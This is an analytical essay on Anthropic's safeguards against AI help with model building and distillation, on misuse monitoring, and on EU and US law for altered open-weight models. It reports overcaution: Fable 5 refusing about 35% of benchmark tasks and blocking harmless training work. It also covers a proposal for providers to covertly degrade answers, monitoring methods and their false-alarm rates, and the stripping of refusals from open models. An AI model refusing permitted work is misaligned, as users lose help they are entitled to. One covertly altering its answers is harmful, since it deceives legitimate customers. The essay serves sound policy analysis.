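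Anthropic backed down by the evening of 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised and promised that flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8, as they already did for hacking and biology. It also warned that users might see more false alarms. When safeguards are visible, users can at least complain about mistakes. After the launch, for example, Fable 5 switched models when a journalist asked "What is protein?" *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

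The reversal did not address another objection. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while withholding that help from others. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow. A visible limit gives Anthropic the same advantage as a hidden one, because both slow other companies but not Anthropic. The safety case therefore depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers it slows. It may be more careful than some of them, but the limit also applies to developers with good safeguards.

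Anthropic's documents mix the two motives. In a heading of the revised system card, Anthropic still calls the first version "our competitive use safeguards". *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's page for software developers, justifies the category on the grounds that a request could help someone build a competing model, which the commercial terms restrict. The page doesn't mention the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz considers either motive legitimate, but a rule about competition would allow help with a harmful model that isn't a competitor.

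### What applies now

Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1, gives the most detailed account of the current rule. It describes "a narrow set" of frontier development tasks, with the examples of training across many machines, chip design, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. Distillation is a separate category that includes attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

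In Anthropic's apps, a flagged conversation moves to an Opus model and stays there unless the user switches back. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal unless its programmer has set up a fallback model. No fallback model is recommended for requests for the model's private reasoning.

Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the frontier rule. It charges for refusals in this category even when the user receives no output, partly to make probing more expensive. It justifies the charge by citing a low volume of false alarms in the category as of September. A researcher flagged by mistake may therefore pay for both the refusal and the other model's answer.

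It is unclear whether the rule applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz writes that Fable 5.2 differs from Mythos 5.2 only in having stricter safeguards, primarily in those two fields, so there could be stricter safeguards in other fields too. The support page doesn't cover Fable 5.2, and the developer page doesn't list it among the models with classifiers. Nothing on either page suggests that Anthropic has dropped the rule.

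The developer page lists Claude Opus 5.5 but doesn't specify which categories apply to it. Opus 5.5 led PostTrainBench in November, so if the frontier rule covers the model, the rule still permits a lot of small-scale training.

Less is known about comparable rules at other companies. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. OpenAI used a version of PostTrainBench in its system card for GPT-5.6, so it evidently saw no need to block the training of small models during testing. Developers of open-weight models can't enforce limits like these on private copies.

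### Small models and confused benchmarks

Training a small specialised model takes one rented chip and a short script. It doesn't require designing a chip or training across thousands of machines, so the frontier rule isn't aimed at the shop owner or at someone training a small model to write fraudulent messages. If the rule did flag them, they would get help from Opus 4.8, which was only a few points behind the best agents on PostTrainBench last summer.

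The rule could matter more to a well-funded builder. Retraining one of the largest open-weight models takes many chips working together, which is close to the work the rule restricts. But a team that can pay for those chips probably includes someone who knows how to use them, and it could also use an open-weight agent.

The distillation safeguards are slightly more relevant, because a builder may need a frontier model's answers as training data. But a small project needs far fewer answers than the campaigns Anthropic described. The agent in the PostTrainBench run described earlier used 30,000 examples for its final model. At the average rate per account in Anthropic's figures, 45 accounts could collect that many, and someone willing to work slowly could use fewer.

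Safeguards can nevertheless interfere with harmless training. Fable 5 refused some of PostTrainBench's work, although the benchmark involves only small models and one chip. It isn't clear which classifier was responsible. The training may have triggered the frontier rule, or the tests, which include graduate-level science questions and medical conversations, may have triggered the biology classifier. A public dataset could also have caused a refusal, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

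Long tasks make false alarms more likely to matter. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the turns in a harmless training run, independently of one another. In a run of 104 turns, the length of the one described earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99^104 ≈ 65%

One false alarm could stop the run or switch it to a weaker model for the remaining hours. If the false-alarm rate were 0.03%, the chance of at least one in a run would fall to about 3%. False alarms probably cluster in certain projects, though, so most runs would have none and a few would have many.

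Fable 5 was also hard to evaluate on other benchmarks, though mainly because of its biology and cybersecurity classifiers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators handled answers that came from Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted them as part of Fable's score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another in which every refusal counted as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching to Opus partway through.

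The choice of method can greatly change a result. In an invented example, Fable refuses 35% of tasks and succeeds on 80% of the rest, and Opus succeeds on 60% of the tasks Fable refuses.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only tasks that Fable completed itself | 80% | 80% |
| Opus's answers included | 65% × 80% + 35% × 60% | 73% |
| Refusals counted as failures | 65% × 80% | 52% |

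A company choosing a product might want the 73% score, since customers get that performance if the switch is automatic. Someone assessing the danger of the underlying model would want a figure closer to 80%, though the refused tasks may have been harder than the rest. Evaluators could distinguish the two only because they could see which requests Fable had refused. If a limit on frontier development were hidden, they would have had a single lower score and no way to correct it.

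### Other tools a developer has

A developer can also limit help with building tools through its terms, how it admits customers, and what records it keeps. Each of these becomes less effective, in a different way, if the builder can switch to a capable open-weight agent.

| Tool | What it could catch | Who bears the cost | After a switch to an open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Known companies with contracts or reputations to protect | Customers who obey the rules | The builder has no contract with the developer to break |
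| Identity checks | Mass fake accounts and people who return after a ban | Students, small firms, people without accepted documents | Only a company renting out chips might ask who the builder is |
| Vetted access | People with no credible reason to need an advanced skill | Independent researchers and newcomers | Vetting protects only the skills that closed models still do better |
| Data retention | Builders whose purpose becomes clear later | Customers with confidential data | The developer has no record of later work |
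| Account monitoring | Large-scale collection, or projects whose purpose shows | Users flagged by mistake | The developer sees only the help already given |

A company can close an account for breaching its terms of service, but only after someone notices the breach. A ban on building competing models also fits this risk poorly, because a model that writes fraudulent messages needn't compete with Claude. The shop owner's email sorter arguably competes a little, since she could have paid to use Claude instead. Anthropic presumably wouldn't object, but a cautious business might hire a lawyer to check.

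Anthropic tightened identity checks in February for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, because people had most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The same routes serve people with little money and few credentials. The checks make large networks of accounts more expensive to run, but the US agencies describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and a network of resellers that hides who is sending the requests. A person building one small model can sign up under a real name, though investigators might be able to find them later.

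Anthropic already gives vetted users access to some restricted capabilities. Its Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs let approved organisations use Mythos 5.2, and individuals could also apply for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. Neither programme is for research on training language models. A similar programme for academics who study training or safety would address some of the objections in the June protest, but Anthropic would then decide who may study the technology it sells.

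Conversation records are useful because a builder's purpose may become clear only months after the work. If police find a harmful model, a developer that kept the builder's conversations can look for others who worked in the same way. But many businesses don't want their conversations kept. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, users welcomed Fable 5.1's support at launch for zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store their requests. A hospital preparing a model for medical notes has good reasons to insist on this, but a criminal with a business account would also benefit.

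*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newest monitoring method, in which Claude assesses every conversation right after it responds. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since June, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

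Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful. The method would flag 78 of these and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. The urgency scores should help reviewers decide where to start. A bigger limitation for tool-building help is that the 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for builders whom both systems missed. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test on people building specialised models.

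A verdict on each conversation might ease the conflict over privacy, since a company could keep the one-sentence explanation and delete the rest. But a note that someone asked for a training script would be little use later, because the company would have the same note about thousands of other customers.

### The return of hidden weakening

Three months after Anthropic apologised for the hidden limit, the US agencies recommended a similar measure against distillation. According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), the agencies want providers to alter answers subtly, without telling the user, when the providers are highly confident that a request is part of a malicious campaign.

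The case for the agencies' proposal is better than the case for the June rule. Anthropic had planned to weaken answers because of their subject, which would have affected honest researchers by design, while the agencies' proposal depends on evidence about who is asking and why. If a provider blocks an account, a large network moves to another one, whereas worse answers could spoil the training data before the company collecting it notices. But such companies are likely to look for this. The agencies' own advisory says they use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A small builder with one account is less likely to check as carefully, but a provider is also less likely to have the high confidence about that builder that the proposal requires.

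If a provider mistook a legitimate customer for one of these campaigns, altering its answers would be worse than visibly blocking it. For example, a hospital with permission to train a note-taking model on a provider's answers might send a large batch of requests through a reseller, which could look much like a campaign. If the provider altered the answers, the hospital could train errors into its model without knowing it had anything to appeal.

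## What the law asks of someone who alters a model

Anthropic can set rules only for its own customers, but a law can also bind someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further. The European Union's AI Act comes with unusually detailed guidance on altering models. A person who fine-tunes a small model has almost no obligations under the Act, mainly because the guidance measures an alteration by the computing power it takes.

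### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models apply only to the provider. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and first supplies it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who alters another company's model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is the number of operations, or single calculations, used in training:

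operations used for the alteration > 1/3 × operations used to train the original

Someone who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed one instead. The fixed figure is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

These rules still stand. The Commission repeated the one-third rule in its published answers in April 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, treats the guidelines as current. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law from that month, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but left model providers' duties in force. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the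 Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The arithmetic for a small model

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one H100 chip. The Commission puts the chip's peak speed at 989 trillion operations a second. At about 40% of that speed, the run uses:

36,000 seconds × 989 trillion × 40% ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations

For the original training, the guidelines offer an approximation of six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 4 billion weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about:

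6 × (4 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations

A third of that is 2.9 × 10^23, about 20,000 times as much as the ten-hour run used. The table converts each threshold into rented time on an H100 at the same speed.

| Amount of training | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Rent at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour run | 1.4 × 10^19 | 10 | $30 |
| Fixed threshold, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 23,000 | $70,000 |
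| One third of the 4-billion-weight model | 2.9 × 10^23 | 202,000 | $607,000 |
| Fixed threshold, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $7 million |

Even the lowest threshold is about 2,300 times the compute used in the ten-hour run. A much richer builder could also stay below the limit. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 hours, and renting a third of those hours would cost about $2.1 million. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a budget of perhaps seven figures, could therefore be above or below the limit.

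Help from a frontier model adds little to the computation that the Commission counts. For models outside the systemic-risk category, the Commission counts only the computation that directly changes the weights, so using a frontier model to write data and scripts adds nothing. For systemic-risk models, it also counts the computation used to generate unpublished training data, but not the computation used to train the model that generated the data.

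### Whether the threshold was meant for small models

The European Commission didn't intend the threshold to catch small-scale fine-tuning. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare the vast majority of developers. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few alterations currently reach the threshold, but it expects more to do so as people use more computing power to alter models. It seems to have had in mind companies like Cursor, which, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, built its Composer 2 product on Moonshot's Kimi.

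The duties wouldn't do much to prevent misuse. An ordinary provider has to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A modifier has to do this only for the alteration, and free open-source releases are exempt from the documentation. Even if someone published an unrestricted model for writing fraudulent messages and crossed the threshold, the model rules would mainly require a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

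Lowering the threshold to cover ten-hour runs would therefore create paperwork for people who adapt small models to minority languages, while fraudsters would ignore it. Many builders would still fall outside the law, because a person who keeps a model for private use generally hasn't placed it on the market, and a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks well isn't a general-purpose model, however much computation went into it.

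However, the threshold is a poor measure of risk. The Commission reasons that an alteration this large will change a model significantly, which is plausible, but a smaller one might too. Removing refusals accounted for much of the rise in gpt-oss's biology scores, and it takes little computing power. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk. This seems unlikely, because the Commission's FAQ states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold.

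### What the original developer has to foresee

Developers of systemic-risk models have heavier duties. They must test their models, including by attacking the safeguards, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties apply to open-weight models too. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and security, and developers can easily foresee that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals.

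These developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Under its safety chapter, developers should use safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and should take their method of release into account. This standard is hard to meet for open-weight models, because no known safeguard survives enough further training.

The Commission thinks that an original developer can't reasonably foresee how an alteration above the one-third threshold will change systemic risk, so it makes the modifier responsible for that change. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a smaller alteration. The original developer of a systemic-risk model has a general duty to assess foreseeable misuse, which partly fills this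 gap. Training the 4-billion-weight model took about a twelfth of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer doesn't have this duty unless the Commission designates the model individually. The person who alters the model doesn't have the duty either.

Under the Act and the code, helping to build another model is one use of a frontier model, so a developer should consider it if it could foreseeably cause large-scale harm. Neither has a separate duty covering such help. The code also lists automating AI research among the capabilities to consider. As under Anthropic's policy, a small tool for fraud would probably fall outside the assessment.

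Enforcement also works better against companies than against individuals. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office mostly relies on technical discussions with developers and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. That might work with Meta or Alibaba, but the office can't hold discussions with an anonymous uploader. Even if it orders a provider to withdraw a model from the market, people who have already downloaded the model will still have their copies.

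### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, about 7 million times as many as the ten-hour run used. The total includes fine-tuning, but only operations the developer itself used, so someone who fine-tunes another developer's model doesn't have to count the operations used to train the original.

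Covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". A specialised model counts as other software, so a developer whose model helped to build one would presumably have to judge how much that help contributed to the harm. This provision addresses the problem more directly than anything in the EU's guidelines, but it applies only to catastrophes.

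New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Even the earlier version would not have covered small projects, since $5 million is more than 150,000 times the cost of the ten-hour run.

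President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His order can't repeal those laws, but a successful court challenge could block them. The federal rules most relevant to a small harmful model are criminal laws that predate the model or apply to its output.

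### The House chairmen's report

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed limits on Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They attribute the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. They also attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

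The chairmen recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They also call for building American alternatives, tracking which models are in use, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit extraction. A bill already moving through Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

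These limits depend on where a model comes from, not on how someone has altered it. They might protect a power company from a model with hidden flaws, but someone building a tool for fraud doesn't need a federal contract. That person could also start from an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, and a stronger American open-weight model would be a better starting point. Penalties for illicit extraction might slow the improvement of Chinese models but would hardly affect someone who collects a few thousand answers.

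The chairmen compare the models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. They warn that removing the models later would take years and cost billions. Replacing a model is often easier than replacing a phone network, especially if an outside provider runs it. Airbnb told the inquiry that it used a limited number of Chinese models through outside providers and relied overwhelmingly on American ones. A company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own data would have more work to redo.

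### Laws against the harmful product or act

Criminal law applies regardless of how much training a model took, so it avoids the threshold problem. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes breaking into a computer whether the intruder used a frontier model, a specialised model or no AI. Since May 2025, the Take It Down Act has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones.

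Some laws also apply before an attack. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending it to be used for hacking offences. This would probably cover fine-tuning a model for that purpose, even if the training took ten minutes. A 2013 EU directive includes a similar offence for programs designed or adapted primarily for such crimes. Both offences depend on intent, so a security researcher who builds the same model to test defences may not be breaking the law. But intent can be difficult to prove, and investigators first have to find the model.

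The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has added a similar ban to the AI Act. It prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, and it has no minimum computing-power threshold.

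A supplier breaks the new rules if the system is intended for this material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". The developer of a general image generator therefore has to prevent easy misuse but isn't automatically responsible for everything that others could retrain it to do. A person who retrains the generator to undress people and then offers it as an app is responsible.

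This approach seems to suit small specialised tools better than a compute threshold, because it targets the harmful purpose and leaves most fine-tuning alone. However, the ban covers AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A person who publishes only the altered weights might argue that the ban doesn't apply. The approach would also be harder to apply to hacking than to sexual images made without consent, because attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities.

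### Customer checks by cloud providers

Most people who train a model need to rent chips, so cloud companies are an obvious place for a check. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would not have affected an American renting one chip.

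Identity checks on every customer would give investigators a record after a crime and might deter some people. They wouldn't show what a model is for, since training a fraud model and training a shop owner's email sorter place similar demands on a chip. To find out, a provider would have to inspect customers' data, which a hospital, for example, could not readily allow. A person could also avoid the check by fine-tuning a small model on a good gaming computer.

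Checks make more sense for large projects. Providers could be required to report customers who use more than 10,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $30,000. The rule would not affect anyone doing fewer than 1,000 ten-hour runs on a single H100, but it could detect an attempt to retrain one of the largest open-weight models. It would also cover many university laboratories, so the reports should probably go to a confidential register and not delay the work. A determined builder could stay below the threshold by dividing experiments among several providers, though one large training run is harder to divide.

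### Duties on hosting platforms

The Commission treats the uploader, not a platform such as Hugging Face, as a model's provider. EU law separately requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a service that ignores a valid report can lose its protection from liability. But a model isn't illegal just because it doesn't refuse harmful requests, so this duty doesn't cover most unrestricted models.

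Lawmakers could make removals and access checks compulsory instead of leaving them to each platform. A few large platforms host many of the models, so a rule would be easier to enforce against those platforms than against thousands of uploaders. However, an uploader could still move a model to another site.

A duty to search every model for misuse would harm open research more than a duty to act on specific reports. If an automated check wrongly flagged 0.5% of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories, more than 16,000 harmless projects would need human review, over twice the number of models labelled as having no safeguards. A platform facing fines might delete many of them without looking closely. Acting on specific reports, with a right of appeal, would catch fewer harmful models but also remove fewer useful ones.

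### Liability for people who alter models

The person who removes a model's safeguards knows what they have changed and can decide whether to share the result. Making that person pay for resulting harm would encourage caution without requiring a regulator to approve each model. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through several developers in different countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable. This rule would resolve some of that uncertainty.

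The EU's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable as if it had made the product, whether or not the change meets the AI Act's one-third threshold. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. In principle, the company selling an unrestricted model for $35 a month could be liable, while a volunteer who gives one away would not be.

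Removing the exemption would deter volunteer researchers more than criminals. If an altered model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to $50 million of harm, its uploader would face an expected cost of $5,000. A researcher who earns nothing from the model would probably stop sharing it, but an anonymous criminal would expect never to pay. Courts would also struggle to establish that a particular altered model had caused the harm, because the attacker could have used many others.

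It would be fairer to limit liability to people who knew of a serious danger or recklessly ignored it. A university that published an altered model to study refusals could cite its precautions in its defence, unlike someone who advertised the same model for ransomware. Victims would still have nobody to sue if the uploader was anonymous or had no money.

### Testing open weights before release

Governments could require developers to test altered copies of an open-weight model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A legal requirement would stop competitors from releasing sooner by skipping the test. Governments could also ask developers to state what budget, skills and access to frontier agents they assumed an attacker would have.

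A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford a seven-figure test. For the 4-billion-weight model, training would cost about $1.8 million at the rental price used above, so a $1 million test would add more than half to that cost. A university or small company might give up on releasing its model. Cheaper tests that only remove refusals and measure what the model can then do would suit smaller models better, with the full test reserved for models near the frontier.

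Open research also suffers if testing leads developers to withhold models. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Instead of cancelling a release, a developer who finds a problem can give selected researchers access first or filter dangerous material out of the training data. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the model's training computation, but it also removed many harmless documents, and the developer would have to train the model again.

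A national testing law can't protect a country from weights published elsewhere. EU rules apply to foreign developers who release models on the EU market, but a person can still download a copy from a site that doesn't comply. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reviewed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements in an area that includes governance of open-source AI. If only some countries required tests, the developers most likely to comply would be those with offices and customers there, and they may already be more careful.
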